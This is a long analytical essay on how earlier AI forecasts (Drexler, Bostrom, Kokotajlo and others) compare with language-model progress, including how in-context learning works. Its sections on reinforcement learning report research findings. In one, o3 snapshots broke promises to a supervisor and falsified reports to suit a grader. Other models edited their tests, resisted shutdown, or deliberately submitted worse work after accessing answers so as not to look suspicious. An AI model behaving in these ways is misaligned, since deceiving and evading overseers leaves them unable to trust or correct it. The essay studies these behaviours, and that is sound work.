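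People could know about a possibility and still set it aside, as the alignment researcher Paul Christiano did. In *Unsupervised learning and AI control*, an essay from the mid-2010s, he reported that AI researchers he talked to strongly expected unsupervised learning to let users give instructions in ordinary language, which the system would understand and carry out correctly. He called this "a very reasonable hypothesis" but still advised safety researchers to assume that future systems would resemble the reinforcement learning of the day, a term he used broadly to include learning from labelled examples. He argued that nobody knew what future unsupervised learning would look like, whereas researchers could run experiments on existing methods.

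That choice was defensible, though it looks like underweighting. Christiano also pointed out that developers might use unsupervised learning to give a system knowledge and then need further training to get useful behaviour out of it. OpenAI later made ChatGPT in roughly this way, so work on learning from human feedback proved useful anyway. His essay counts against the claim that planners simply listened to the wrong people, because he had listened to the right ones and had reasons for doing something else.

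The first forecasts that were clearly about language models came after GPT-2. *Implications of GPT-2*, a short post by a forum user called Gurkenglas that Janus later found, proposed having a future version of GPT-2 write one side of a conversation with a human judge. If the judge couldn't tell it from a person, people could use it to simulate a group of AI safety researchers working on the problem. Gurkenglas also noticed that this would be a source of superintelligence that didn't necessarily involve a machine maximising some goal.

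Commenters doubted that GPT-2 could even sort a list of four numbers, and one bet that it would often fail to find the median of five. Others argued about which prompt would produce the best conversation, and the thread ended with a suggestion that somebody develop a theory of prompts. The discussion was remarkable for 2019, but it was only a few paragraphs on a specialist forum and included no dates or probabilities.

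Steve Byrnes developed the idea much further that year in *Self-Supervised Learning and AGI Safety*. He considered AGI built entirely by self-supervised learning "a live possibility but far from certain", and he saw that its safety problems would differ from those of reinforcement learning. Such a system would learn about human language and values from what people had written, but it would also tend to predict what a flawed human might say instead of the truth. He suggested marking some of the training text as reliable and putting the same mark in front of a question. He also asked whether a little reinforcement learning at the end could make the system easier to use. In a follow-up, *Self-supervised learning & manipulative predictions*, he worried that a predictor placed in an interactive setting might start giving manipulative answers.

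Even Byrnes thought researchers were more likely to first find networks that worked more like the brain. He considered it less likely, though not impossible, that they would get to AGI by scaling up the transformer "to some ridiculous size".

OpenAI was willing to bet on size. Its researchers had found that a language model's loss falls along a smooth curve as the computing power used in training grows. For GPT-3 the curve was

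L = 2.57 × C^(−0.048)

where L is the loss and C is the computing power in petaflop/s-days, each of which is a day's work for a machine doing 10¹⁵ calculations a second. Multiplying C by ten cuts the loss by about 10 per cent. GPT-3 used 3,640 petaflop/s-days, which gives a loss of about 1.73, and Gwern worked out that a thousand times as much computing would bring it down to about 1.24. He had expected the curve to start bending before models reached GPT-3's size, but it didn't.

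The formula's numerical forecast of loss held, but the formula does not specify which abilities a model has at a loss of 1.73. Gwern asked whether anyone had predicted quantitatively that those abilities would appear where they did, and answered, "Not that I know of."

### Could anyone have picked them out beforehand?

With enough forecasters, somebody will be right by luck. Suppose 200 people each write a story about the next five years of AI, and each has a 2 per cent chance of doing as well as Kokotajlo by accident. The chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.98²⁰⁰, or about 98 per cent. With only five writers, it is about 10 per cent.

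How much credit Kokotajlo deserves therefore depends on how many people were trying to predict AI's progress. He challenged anyone who held his errors against him to produce their own story from 2021 that was as detailed and more accurate. Few people write forecasts like his, which counts in his favour. But many more people make bold claims about AI, and most of their forecasts are now forgotten. *Review of state-of-the-arts in artificial intelligence* (2016) extrapolated from progress in deep learning to a fairly high chance of human-level AI within five to ten years. That forecast doesn't look foolish in 2026, but the survey is still little known.

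Other forecasts have done less well. *Grading my 2022 predictions for 2025* (2025) gave a D to a prediction, made in 2022, that a post written by AI would win 30 votes on LessWrong. Kokotajlo had made a similar prediction for 2025, with a threshold of 100, and neither he nor Collier could remember it coming true. *Situational awareness a two year scorecard* (2026) graded eight major predictions from an essay that forecast AGI by 2027, and found three on track, one clearly wrong and four too early to judge. Kokotajlo's next scenario, "AI 2027", overestimated the pace of progress. AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) put measured progress at about 65 per cent of the pace he and his co-authors had predicted. That's a respectable result, but weaker than his 2021 story would lead people to expect.

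Judging researchers by their expertise would not have helped much in choosing whom to believe. When LeCun called reinforcement learning the cherry on the cake, researchers at DeepMind answered with a picture of a cake covered in cherries. Pieter Abbeel, a professor at Berkeley, showed the picture in a 2017 talk and described a way to get more reward signals from each attempt by treating wherever the system ended up as if it had been the goal. These were leading researchers, and in 2017 their working systems were the more impressive ones.

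Legg faced the same problem in the comments under his 2009 post. Carl Shulman asked how he could be 90 per cent confident when other people who knew as much about AI and the brain disagreed. Legg replied that very few people followed all of neuroscience, AI and trends in computing power, and that the few he had asked gave similar estimates, though he admitted his sample was probably biased. Shulman then named Josh Tenenbaum, an expert in both fields who disagreed strongly. Legg answered, "Let's hope that he's right". An outsider reading this exchange in 2009 would have had no good way to tell whether Legg or Tenenbaum was right.

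Gwern's list of the right people has a similar weakness, because the people on it would have given a planner conflicting advice. He explains that DeepMind was looking for the right algorithms one piece at a time, the approach Legg had set out in 2009, and so didn't build GPT-3. Kokotajlo praises Legg but says that Amodei, who is also on the list, was too optimistic about when AGI would arrive. The people on the list mostly shared a belief that more computing power would matter a great deal. That would have been a useful clue, but Gwern had spent years dismissing people who believed it, because their arguments looked to him like numerology.

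OpenAI's willingness to spend money on its belief doesn't necessarily show that it foresaw what happened. Gwern points out that OpenAI could never have beaten DeepMind at DeepMind's own approach, so it had little to lose by trying another. A company in that position might make the same bet without knowing anything its rivals didn't.

Kokotajlo used a method other people could have copied. He told Collier that he had looked at existing technology and asked what the obvious next step was. A model that predicts text well can be trained to generate it, which produces a chatbot. A chatbot can write notes to itself and search the web to reach better answers, and then several of them can check one another's work. For the size of future models, he extrapolated trends from work by Ajeya Cotra, another forecaster. He thinks he was lucky to get the exact years right, but none of the reasoning depended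 on secret information. He also recalled that people he knew at OpenAI and Anthropic thought the story seemed about right when he posted it, so a planner could have heard much the same thing by asking people at those companies.

The pattern of his mistakes supports this explanation, because his errors would probably have been more evenly spread if he had just been lucky. He did well where the next step depended mainly on what a model could do, and badly where it depended on factory construction, politics or what would make money. He later said he should have done rough calculations before predicting that assistants would play video games with their users, since processing the images is expensive and few people would pay much extra for it.

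Other people could have used the method on GPT-2 in February 2019, as Gurkenglas did, and had almost four years' warning of ChatGPT. Most didn't, even after GPT-3 made the evidence much stronger. Five months after its release, Gwern could find no comparable model from another lab that was even a tenth of its size. The method is much less helpful for earlier years because the user has to choose the right system to start from. A planner in 2016 who asked for the obvious next step would most likely have started with AlphaGo.

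## The view that the surprises left the main claims standing

A planner who based forecasts on AlphaGo in 2016 would have been wrong about the technology, but some people think the planner could still have been right about what mattered. Scenarios of advanced AI are usually meant to make a point, such as that a capable machine with the wrong goal would be hard to stop, and that point may not depend on how the machine is trained.

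### Drexler's AI services

A good example is *Reframing Superintelligence* (Drexler, 2019), published a month before OpenAI announced GPT-2. In it, Eric Drexler, an engineer known for his early work on nanotechnology, objected to picturing superintelligent AI as one agent with goals of its own. In *How (and why) to read Drexler on AI*, a long-time reader calls this rejection of human-like pictures of AI a cornerstone of Drexler's thinking.

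Drexler called his alternative model comprehensive AI services. A service is a task that a system performs for a client, such as translating a page or designing a part, normally with a limited scope and a deadline. In this model, general intelligence is the ability to keep developing new services. The collection of systems has this ability as a whole, so no single machine needs to have it.

Drexler thought progress could still become extremely fast. He argued that AI will let people gradually automate or speed up every human task, including the parts of AI research that people still do. This does not require a machine that rewrites itself, because one system can search for better network designs while others design chips or run tests. Drexler accepted that these AI services would make dangerous agents easier to build, and he expected somebody to build one unless others actively prevented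 it. But he thought the practical reasons for building one were weak, since the services could already do everything useful that an agent could.

In 2023, with GPT-4 available, Drexler reviewed the report section by section. He judged that his abstract model fitted reality "quite well", although language models were very different from anything he had anticipated. He was assessing his own work, but others have also judged it favourably. In Import AI's *My agents are working. Are yours?* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark credits him with seeing, before ChatGPT, that people would first encounter powerful AI as a set of improving services.

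The claim about research has held up well. Drexler's examples in 2023 were language models that generate training data for other language models, and models that provide the feedback used in training. Both were ordinary practice by 2026. He also correctly predicted, following the computer scientist Stuart Russell, that systems would learn what people approve of from news, fiction, advice columns and law, though he did not expect the kind of system that would do so.

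He did much worse on specialisation. In 2019 he asked why anyone would expect a compelling advantage from training one undifferentiated system to converse, drive and do AI research. He was thinking of reinforcement learning, and researchers were then struggling to transfer skills even between similar video games. Pre-training on text later gave a single model much of that range. In his review he admitted that he had envisioned specialised systems for specialised services.

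Matthew Barnett, who studies AI progress, thought this gap changed the picture considerably. In *Updating Drexler's CAIS model* (2023), he wrote that the report had given him the impression that developers would train a new model from scratch for each task, starting with the cheapest tasks. That might make sense with the tiny training budgets of 2018, but not when a good model takes 10²⁵ calculations to train. Suppose training a model costs F and adapting it to a task costs a. For n tasks, separate models cost n × F, while one shared model costs F + n × a. With a thousand tasks and an adaptation cost of F/1,000, the separate models cost 1,000F and the shared model costs 2F.

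Barnett still regarded this as an update to Drexler's model and credited him with predicting millions of AIs instead of one unified system. A commenter disagreed, because the copies of GPT-4 had the same memories and largely the same values, and the field had ended up with three big labs and three big models. Barnett answered that the copies didn't plot together or pursue long-term aims, and that each provided a bounded service. Another reader recalled Drexler saying that the whole ecosystem of services might fit on one floor of DeepMind's building. That may well be what he meant, but a planner can't learn much about who will control AI from a model that covers both a crowd of small firms and one floor of one company.

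The difference also matters for safety. Drexler wanted independent systems to propose, criticise and test one another's work. If the critic is a copy of the system it checks, it will probably miss many of the same mistakes. In 2023 he replied that developers can make copies differ through further training and prompts. That is true, but it's unclear how independent the copies become.

Drexler's claim that general agents offer "no compelling value" looks weaker still. One reader of the review pointed out that anybody who wants more money would value an agent that earned it with little supervision. Drexler conceded that language models might make general agents easier to build, and that people would probably build them. But he has kept the underlying idea. *Framework for a Hypercapable World*, a later summary of his thinking, begins from the principle that "Intelligence is a resource, not an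 entity" and recommends structured workflows without autonomous agents. Most agents in 2026 work on tasks that somebody gave them, so he could fairly call them services. But the companies that build them are competing to make them work for longer with less supervision, and he had expected little demand for that.

### A danger that doesn't depend on the design

Nate Soares, an AI safety researcher, told Drexler that dividing AI into services wouldn't avoid the problem of controlling it. He said that either the services would be too limited to matter, or one of them would contain enough general intelligence to bring the whole problem back.

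That difficulty comes from two of Bostrom's arguments. The orthogonality thesis is that more or less any level of intelligence can go with more or less any final goal, so a very capable system need not have goals people would approve of. The instrumental convergence thesis is that many goals lead to the same intermediate ones, such as staying in existence, protecting the original goal from changes and acquiring resources. The computer scientist Marvin Minsky gave an early example in conversation with Drexler around 1990. A machine whose only goal is to play the best possible game of chess has a reason to turn everything it can reach into chess-playing hardware.

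Neither argument assumes a particular way of building the machine, so both could apply to an evolved program, a copied brain or a language model. But Drexler pointed out that the second argument requires a wide-ranging goal about the future, a limit that readers often miss. Google's translation system has no goal beyond translating the current sentence, however intelligent it becomes, and acquiring resources would only delay the translation. A model that only predicts text seems to fall outside the argument for much the same reason. Whether Bostrom's warning applied to language models therefore depended on what developers did with them after pre-training.

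### How reinforcement learning came back

OpenAI had already used reinforcement learning (RL) with human raters to turn a text predictor into ChatGPT. From 2024, developers used RL on a much larger scale to improve the models' abilities. Reasoning models write out a long chain of thought before they answer. OpenAI released its first, o1, in September 2024, and the Chinese company DeepSeek published a method for training its own, R1, in January 2025.

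The training works roughly as follows. A developer gives the model a problem whose answer a program can check, such as a calculation or a piece of code with tests. The model writes several attempts, the program scores each one, and the training makes the choices in the better attempts more likely. In one common method, group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), each attempt i gets an advantage

Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean(r)) / sd(r)

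where rᵢ is its reward, and the mean and standard deviation cover all the attempts at that problem. If two of eight attempts pass, with a reward of 1 for a pass and 0 for a failure, each pass gets an advantage of about 1.73 and each failure about −0.58. Nobody has to show the model how to solve the problem. In 2025 and 2026 developers applied the same idea to agents that search the web, run programs and edit files over many steps.

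This changes the argument about goals, because the model's own words and actions now determine its reward, as actions did for the game-playing agents of the 2010s. The main difference is that the model has already been trained on a large part of what people have written, including a good deal about how companies train AI.

RL can also strengthen habits that nobody chose to reward. *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) studies this with the Price equation from evolutionary biology, substituting reward for reproductive success. In its simplest form, the equation gives the change in a trait's average level as the trait's covariance with reproductive success, divided by average reproductive success. The researchers first trained a small artificial system with GRPO and gave some of its actions a trait that did not affect the reward. The trait became more common when it tended to accompany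 good actions and rarer when it accompanied mostly bad ones.

### Pleasing the grader

The habit of working out what the grader rewards might spread in this way, because it helps on almost any task. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) tested for this habit in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, a paper from a project by OpenAI and the safety lab Apollo Research. They call a model reward-seeking to the extent that its behaviour depends on what it believes the grader rewards. This is hard to observe because a model trying to write good code and one trying to get a good mark will usually write the same code.

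The team's solution was to change the models' beliefs. They had a language model write thousands of fictional memos, articles and forum threads about what different parties prefer. They trained one copy of the model under study on documents in which the grader favoured a coding style, such as double quotation marks, and the developer's leadership favoured the opposite. A second copy got the reverse. The measure was

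gap = R(grader for, leadership against) − R(grader against, leadership for)

where R is the share of answers that use the style. A positive gap means that the model sides with the grader. The documents described only what people and graders wanted, never how AI models behave, so the model had no behaviour to imitate.

Setting the two parties against each other fixed a problem in the team's earlier attempts. The team had trained one model to please OpenAI's leadership, then given it documents in which EU law favoured a certain style. The model inferred that the leadership would endorse EU law, and adopted the style. Likewise, a model that changed its behaviour after being given documents about the grader alone might have inferred that users wanted the same thing.

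They then applied the method to four snapshots from one training run of o3, a later OpenAI reasoning model, which had received no safety training. Averaged over 14 coding tests, the snapshots sided more with the grader as the run went on, whether the opposing party was users, the leadership or EU law. Their choices in conflicts between the other parties changed comparatively little. The rise was strong on two of the four tests the team examined most closely and mixed on the other two.

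The most striking result came from a test of honesty in which the model had to promise a supervisor not to use a file-editing tool, and could then finish its task only by breaking that promise. The table shows how often it did.

| Snapshot | Grader said to reward finishing the task | Grader said to reward honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early in the run | 40% | 24% |
| Late in the run | 87% | 9% |

The belief about the grader multiplied the odds of a broken promise by about two early in the run and by about 68 late in the run. The 87 per cent was close to the late snapshot's rate before it saw any documents, so the documents hadn't taught it to break promises. Its behaviour changed because it learned that the grader rewarded honesty. A second test, on falsifying reports to regulators, gave the same pattern.

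This is good evidence that RL can make a language model's honesty depend on the grader, but it comes from one run of one model, on mostly short tasks. The strength of the effect varied between two other models the researchers looked at, which Redwood Research, another safety lab, had trained with RL until they cheated by editing the tests. The average gap in favour of the grader rose from 33 to 86 percentage points in one and from 2 to 15 in the other.

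The finding partly contradicts Drexler, who argued in 2019 that reward is a signal for adjusting a system during training and need not be something the trained system seeks. Højmark and colleagues accept that a model can earn high rewards without representing reward at all, but the late o3 snapshot behaved as though it did represent reward. Drexler also wrote that optimised components would have "no spare time to daydream about world domination". Yet the o3 snapshots reasoned explicitly about graders in 30 to 32 per cent of transcripts on tests designed to bring this out. Unlike daydreaming, though, thinking about the grader can raise a model's score in training.

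A Facebook comment that Yudkowsky wrote in 2017 looks better in light of the results. A reader of *Updating Drexler's CAIS model* called it more prophetic than Drexler's report. In Yudkowsky's story, a company's neural network seems to settle into good behaviour at about the point where it can predict what earns reward and what people don't want to hear. Barnett found the comment unimpressive, and much of the rest of the story goes far beyond anything found in o3. For example, a hidden agent conceals its abilities and builds a helper outside the company's control.

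### Do well-behaved chatbots count against Bostrom?

Bostrom warned in 2014 that good behaviour by a weak AI would be poor evidence of safety. In his story, smarter systems prove safer for years, first in cars and then in military robots, and people conclude that intelligence makes AI safe. A general AI then becomes more cooperative as it improves, but turns on its makers once it is strong enough to win, which Bostrom called the treacherous turn.

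Barnett thought language models had already weakened this story. When GPT-4 was still among the leading models, he argued that such systems were general, followed instructions and let people shut them down, and that they weren't waiting until they could seize power. He thought people should now expect the problem to be easier than they had believed, though he didn't think it was solved for much more capable AI. He specified that his argument was about what the models did, since the usual reply was that nobody had ever doubted an AI could *understand* what people want.

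His main critic replied that Bostrom had predicted exactly this behaviour from weak systems. If so, it can't change anyone's opinion much. Suppose someone considers Bostrom's theory and a more reassuring one equally likely, and thinks the first gives a 90 per cent chance of well-behaved early chatbots and the second 95 per cent. Seeing such chatbots lowers the probability of Bostrom's theory only from 50 to about 49 per cent. If his theory gave them only a 60 per cent chance, the probability falls to about 39 per cent. Nobody wrote these numbers down in 2014, so both sides can choose the ones that suit them. Barnett complained about this, and said that writers who made no predictions shouldn't get credit for never being wrong.

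The critic also pointed out that a treacherous turn doesn't require pretence. Bostrom imagined an AI whose goal is to make its project's sponsor happy. At first it can do this only by being helpful. Later it becomes clever enough to put electrodes in the sponsor's brain. Its goal was the same throughout, and its early helpfulness was sincere. This answers Barnett's observation that chatbots aren't scheming, but it means that no amount of sincere good behaviour by a weak system could be strong evidence of how it would behave once it became more capable.

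A third reply was that GPT-4 was hardly an agent, so it wasn't the kind of system Bostrom had written about. Barnett answered that if AIs that accept correction are as useful as the dangerous kind, people can build the correctable kind instead, and the danger of the other kind no longer matters.

Here the two sides did make predictions. Barnett expected models to become much better agents over the next few years and to stay about as willing to accept correction and shutdown. The critic feared that problems would appear just as models became good at working towards ambitious goals on their own. So far the evidence leans towards the critic. Højmark and colleagues cite work by Schlatter, Weinstein-Raun and Ladish in which some leading models resisted shutdown when they had unfinished tasks. They also report that the evaluator METR found a higher rate of cheating in OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol than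 in any other public model it had tested with the same setup.

One case resembles feigned good behaviour on a small scale. Anthropic reported that a Claude Mythos model gained unauthorised access to the correct answers for a task, then deliberately submitted a worse solution because a perfect score "would look suspicious if anyone checks". But people could read that reasoning, and models have been caught cheating many times. In Bostrom's story, behaviour improves over a long period before a sudden break. The record up to 2026 mixes helpful work with visible misconduct, which is closer to the gradual course Barnett expected, though less reassuring.

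### Language as a sign of general intelligence

In *Book Review*, Eden also quotes Bostrom's view that anyone who built an AI that understood language as well as an adult would probably have general AI already, or be "but a very short step" from it. The reasoning was that ordinary conversation can draw on almost anything people know, so a machine would need general intelligence to keep up. Writing in 2026, Eden thought the prediction was wrong, because computers could now mostly interpret language but still lacked general intelligence.

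Whether Bostrom was wrong depends on how much time counts as "a very short step." GPT-4 could discuss nearly any subject in 2023, but leading models could then do only a few minutes of software work on their own, and they didn't reach half a day until early 2026. Three years is short compared with the decades many people expected, so Eden's verdict may be too harsh. But in that time, hundreds of millions of people got used to machines that could talk about a plan much better than they could carry one out.

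The critic in Barnett's discussion thought this order was good for safety. If developers had first trained an agent in video games and simulated worlds and only later taught it English, its first signs of friendliness might have been part of a plot. With language first, researchers had time to study the models' internal workings, read their reasoning and use weaker models to supervise stronger ones. He denied that he, Bostrom or Yudkowsky had strongly predicted the other order. But Bostrom's remark about language suggests that Bostrom expected little or no gap between the two, and so didn't plan for these opportunities.

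### Which claims needed the missing detail?

One way to test an old claim is to remove the premises that turned out to be wrong and see whether the argument still supports it. Drexler's argument about research passes this test easily, because it did not assume that each service would have its own model. His hope that services would check one another did depend on that assumption, so it needs a new argument. Bostrom's remark about language fails on a strict reading, because it assumed that only a general intelligence could converse well.

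Instrumental convergence also survives, but the argument doesn't mention training methods, so a surprise about them can neither refute nor support it. It still applies only to systems with wide-ranging goals about the future, and experiments on promises and quotation marks don't show that such systems exist. Højmark and colleagues say that their measure can't distinguish a model that values approval for its own sake from one that uses approval to protect some other aim.

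The cleaning robot example in "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" (2016) held up in part. The worry that the robot would break a vase depended largely on its learning everything from reward, whereas a language model learns from its training text that vases matter. But Redwood's models edited the tests they were supposed to pass, which is nearly the same as a robot switching off its vision to avoid seeing mess, so that kind of cheating was a good problem to research in 2016.

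Even so, the old version of the problem leaves out the effect of what a model reads, which matters in practice. The cleaning robot could exploit its reward only by finding by chance a trick that worked, so people planning for it had no reason to ask what it might read. The late o3 snapshot changed how often it kept a promise because of documents it had read about its grader.

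## Could in-context learning have been predicted?

GPT-3 could change its behavior after reading a few lines in a prompt, without further training, whereas the o3 snapshots had to be trained on documents before those documents affected their behavior. In-context learning is the hardest part of the record to classify. If the evidence available by 2019 pointed to it, planners gave that evidence too little weight and could have done better. Otherwise, listening to other people wouldn't have helped them much.

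### Learning a task from a prompt

Suppose someone gives a language model this prompt:

sea: mer
bread: pain
house: maison
dog:

Given the prompt "sea: mer, bread: pain, house: maison, dog:", a good model continues with "chien" without being told to translate into French. The model's weights are fixed, so the three pairs affect its answer only because the network processes them as input together with "dog". If the pairs had been "sea: SEA", "bread: BREAD" and "house: HOUSE", the same weights should have produced "DOG". The model retains nothing it learned from the pairs when the next prompt arrives without them.

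Brown and colleagues tested all eight sizes of GPT-3 in three conditions. The zero-shot prompts contained only an instruction, the one-shot prompts added one worked example, and the few-shot prompts added many. The table gives the percentage of correct answers for five of the sizes on TriviaQA, a set of general-knowledge questions, and on adding two-digit numbers. The few-shot prompts contained 64 examples for TriviaQA and 50 for addition.

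| Weights | TriviaQA, none | TriviaQA, one | TriviaQA, many | Addition, none | Addition, one | Addition, many |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 125 million | 4.2 | 4.2 | 7.0 | 0.7 | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| 1.3 billion | 19.7 | 26.5 | 32.1 | 0.9 | 4.0 | 4.5 |
| 6.7 billion | 38.7 | 44.4 | 51.6 | 2.5 | 19.6 | 11.9 |
| 13 billion | 41.8 | 51.3 | 57.5 | 15.4 | 73.0 | 55.5 |
| 175 billion | 64.3 | 68.0 | 71.2 | 76.9 | 99.6 | 100.0 |

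TriviaQA scores rise fairly steadily with model size, and the examples help a little at every size. Addition scores barely improve until the model reaches 13 billion weights, then rise sharply. At 6.7 and 13 billion weights, one example works better than fifty, which is odd if each extra example teaches the model more about addition.

To check whether the model had simply memorised the sums, the team searched the training text for 2,000 of the three-digit addition problems from the test and found only 17. The model's wrong answers also included mistakes like failing to carry a one, which suggests that it was attempting the calculation.

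Made-up word puzzles gave better evidence of learning from the prompt. In one, the team put a random punctuation mark or space between the letters of a word and asked for the original. The largest model solved 8 per cent with no examples, 45 per cent with one and 67 per cent with a hundred. The team thought such puzzles were unlikely to be in the training text, so the model had probably picked up the task from the examples. But it solved less than 1 per cent of puzzles that asked it to read a word spelled backwards, even with a hundred examples.

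Brown and colleagues deliberately left open whether the model was learning new tasks from its prompt or recognising tasks it had already met in training. Most research on how in-context learning works has addressed that question.

### Copying what came next last time

The best-known explanation of in-context learning starts with attention heads, the parts of a transformer that carry information from earlier tokens to later ones. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022) describes pairs of heads that work together. The first head marks each token with the token that came before it. The second, the induction head, finds an earlier occurrence of the current token and makes the token that followed it more likely to come next. If A was followed by B earlier in the text, the model is more likely to predict B when A appears again.

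If A was followed by B earlier in a text, an induction head predicts B again the next time A appears. This works for any A and B, including pairs that never occurred together in training. In the opening of *Harry Potter*, for example, once a model has induction heads, it gets much better at finishing "Dursley" when the name comes up again. It also gets worse at predicting the first "Mrs Potter", because "Mrs" has always been followed by "Dursley" until then.

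The team followed 34 transformers through training and measured in-context learning by how much better each model predicted the 500th token of a text than the 50th. In models with more than one layer, this advantage rose abruptly from under 0.15 to about 0.4 in log loss, between 2.5 and 5 billion tokens into training. Induction heads formed in the same window. One-layer models can't build the two-step circuit that induction heads need, and they never gained much from longer text. When the team changed the design so that one layer could build the circuit, one-layer models improved too. In small models made only of attention heads, removing the induction heads at test time eliminated almost all in-context learning.

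That is strong evidence for small models. For large models, the team acknowledged that its only evidence was the coincidence in timing. Something else could have formed at the same time, such as a general ability to combine the work of several layers.

Copying by an induction head also doesn't explain the answer to the French prompt, because "chien" isn't in the prompt. Olsson and colleagues suggested that large models have a looser version of the circuit, which matches similar things instead of identical ones, and they found heads that behaved somewhat like this.

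Yin and Steinhardt (2025), in *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, found that in-context learning depends mostly on a different kind of head, one that carries a function vector, which is a compact internal code for a task such as translating into French. To find these heads, they recorded each head's average output on prompts for a task. Then they gave the model prompts in which the answers had been shuffled among the examples, so that the pairs no longer showed what the task was. If inserting a head's recorded average output made the correct answer more likely, they concluded that the head carried the task.

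They then disabled heads in 12 language models with between 70 million and 7 billion weights. Disabling function-vector heads greatly reduced few-shot accuracy. In models with more than a billion weights, disabling induction heads while sparing the best function-vector heads did about as little harm as disabling heads at random. Earlier researchers had reached a different conclusion mostly because they measured how much better a model predicts the 500th token than the 50th, which is a poor guide to few-shot accuracy. Many function-vector heads began training as induction heads, but no heads changed in the opposite direction, so learning to copy may help models develop function-vector heads.

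Induction heads still matter for some tasks. *A circuit for predicting hierarchical structure in-context in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that removing the induction heads from two models, with 0.5 and 1.5 billion weights, reduced their performance at predicting artificial token sequences to chance. This task is much closer to copying than translation is.

### Guessing the task or fitting a rule

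Another account says less about the parts and more about what they add up to. On this view, which *In-Context Function Learning in Large Language Models* (2026) traces to work from 2021, the model is doing something like Bayesian inference. It behaves as though it had a list of tasks from training and used the prompt to work out which one it is looking at:

p(next | prompt) = Σ p(next | task, prompt) × p(task | prompt)

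Suppose two possible tasks seem equally likely at first, and each example in the prompt is four times as probable under the first as under the second. After three examples, the odds favour the first task by 64 to 1, a probability of about 98 per cent. A fourth example would hardly change that. This pattern fits the largest model's addition results quite well, since one example improved accuracy nearly as much as fifty did.

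A third account has the model running a small learning algorithm inside itself. Suppose the prompt gives pairs of numbers (xᵢ, yᵢ) that follow a rule y = w × x, and the task is to find y for a new x. Gradient descent, the method developers use to train networks, starts from a guess for w and adjusts it to reduce the error. Starting from w = 0, one step gives

w = η × Σ xᵢyᵢ

where η is the size of the step. With the pairs (1, 2) and (2, 4) and a step of 0.2, w comes to 0.2 × (2 + 8) = 2, so the prediction for x = 3 is 6. The same prediction can be written as η × Σ yᵢ(xᵢ × x), which is a sum of the earlier answers, weighted by how well each earlier input matches the new one. A simplified attention layer can compute exactly that. A stack of layers can take several steps, and *Context Collapse* (2026) describes experiments in which transformers trained on such problems learned to do something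 close to it.

*Transformers learn to implement preconditioned gradient descent for in-context learning* (2023) takes this further for transformers trained on random examples of linear regression, the problem of fitting a straight line to data. But ordinary language models are not trained on regression problems. In *Do pretrained Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent?*, Shen, Mishra and Khashabi (2023) compared in-context learning with gradient descent in LLaMa-7B, a model trained on natural text. Examples in the prompt changed the model's outputs differently from gradient descent on the same examples. They called the equivalence an open hypothesis, and for large language models it probably still is.

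### What the work of 2025 and 2026 settled

Brown and colleagues left open whether models learn new tasks from the prompt or recognise tasks they learned in training. Recent work has mostly answered this question, at least for small models. These models can do both, and the variety of tasks in training strongly affects which they do.

In *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally*, Wurgaft, Lubana and colleagues (2025) trained small transformers on problems such as guessing the next ball drawn from an urn. A model can memorise the training urns and work out which one it is seeing, or it can count the colours drawn so far, which also works for new urns. Models memorised when trained on few urns and counted when trained on many. In between, they often counted at first but switched to memorising after more training, and so lost the ability to handle new urns. The researchers explained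 this as a trade-off between how accurate a strategy is and how complicated it is to learn. Their formula, which had three fitted numbers, predicted the models' outputs almost perfectly throughout training without using their weights.

A single model can use both strategies. In *Task Vector Geometry Underlies Dual Modes of Task Inference in Transformers*, Yan, Yang and Zhong (2026) trained small transformers on similar problems, including rolls of loaded dice. For dice from the training set, the model's internal state was a blend of codes for the known dice, each weighted by the Bayesian probability of that die. For unfamiliar dice, the model used a nearly separate part of its internal space, which appeared only when training had included enough different dice. This pattern did not hold for hidden sequences of nested brackets, where no short summary of the text so far is enough. Yan and colleagues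 also found that 12 pre-trained language models represent the task in their middle layers, but this falls well short of showing that those models work like the small ones.

Researchers can now also say when induction heads will form. Aoyama, Wilcox and Schneider (2025), in *Predicting the Emergence of Induction Heads in Language Model Pretraining*, fitted the formula

N = 573,800 × B^0.63 × C^0.38

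where N is the number of training tokens before the heads appear, B is the number of texts in each training step and C is the length of each text in tokens. With 16 texts of 1,024 tokens, the heads should appear after about 46 million tokens. With 512 such texts in each step, it takes about 407 million. The formula's predictions correlated with the results at 0.986 for models from 50 million to 7 billion weights, and the size of the model made no significant difference. The data mattered as well. With texts of 16 tokens or fewer there was too little repetition, and no induction heads formed.

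By 2025, Aoyama and colleagues could predict one part of in-context learning from two settings before training started. But they knew which circuit to look for, and nobody knew that in 2019.

### What pointed to it beforehand

The idea that a network with fixed weights could learn from its input was much older than GPT-3. In 2001 Sepp Hochreiter and two colleagues trained a network on many mathematical functions, and it could then learn a new one from a series of examples with its weights frozen. In 2016 a method called RL² did the same with reinforcement learning. After training on many related games, a network could learn a new game as it played, because its internal memory had come to act as a learning algorithm. Ilya Sutskever worked on both RL² and GPT-3.

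These researchers had set out to make networks that learn to learn, and they chose collections of tasks for that purpose. Hardly anyone had pointed out that ordinary text might already be such a collection. It is full of glossaries, quizzes, tables and lists, where the first few lines show what the later ones will look like. A network that uses the pattern will predict the rest better. People could have made this argument in 2016 from what was known then.

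By February 2019 there was direct evidence. GPT-2 could do several tasks without being trained for them, and larger versions did them better. If a user added "tl;dr" to the end of an article, it would attempt a summary. But it was usually bad at these tasks. Brown and colleagues note that it answered only 4 per cent of the questions in one test correctly and scored more than 35 points below the best system on another. A forecaster could reasonably have seen this as either the start of a trend or a curiosity.

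The best argument that in-context learning was predictable is that the OpenAI researchers who built GPT-3 had already hypothesized that it would improve with scale, and spent a great deal of money testing the idea. Lower loss usually went with better results on particular tasks, so they considered it plausible that in-context learning would improve with model size as strongly as loss had.

But the scaling laws couldn't make the hypothesis more exact, because average loss hides most individual abilities. Suppose one token in 100,000 is the answer to a sum, and the probability a model assigns to the right answer rises from 1 per cent to 100 per cent. The average loss falls by about 0.00005, which is too small a change next to GPT-3's total of about 1.73 for anyone to tell from the loss curve whether the model had learned arithmetic.

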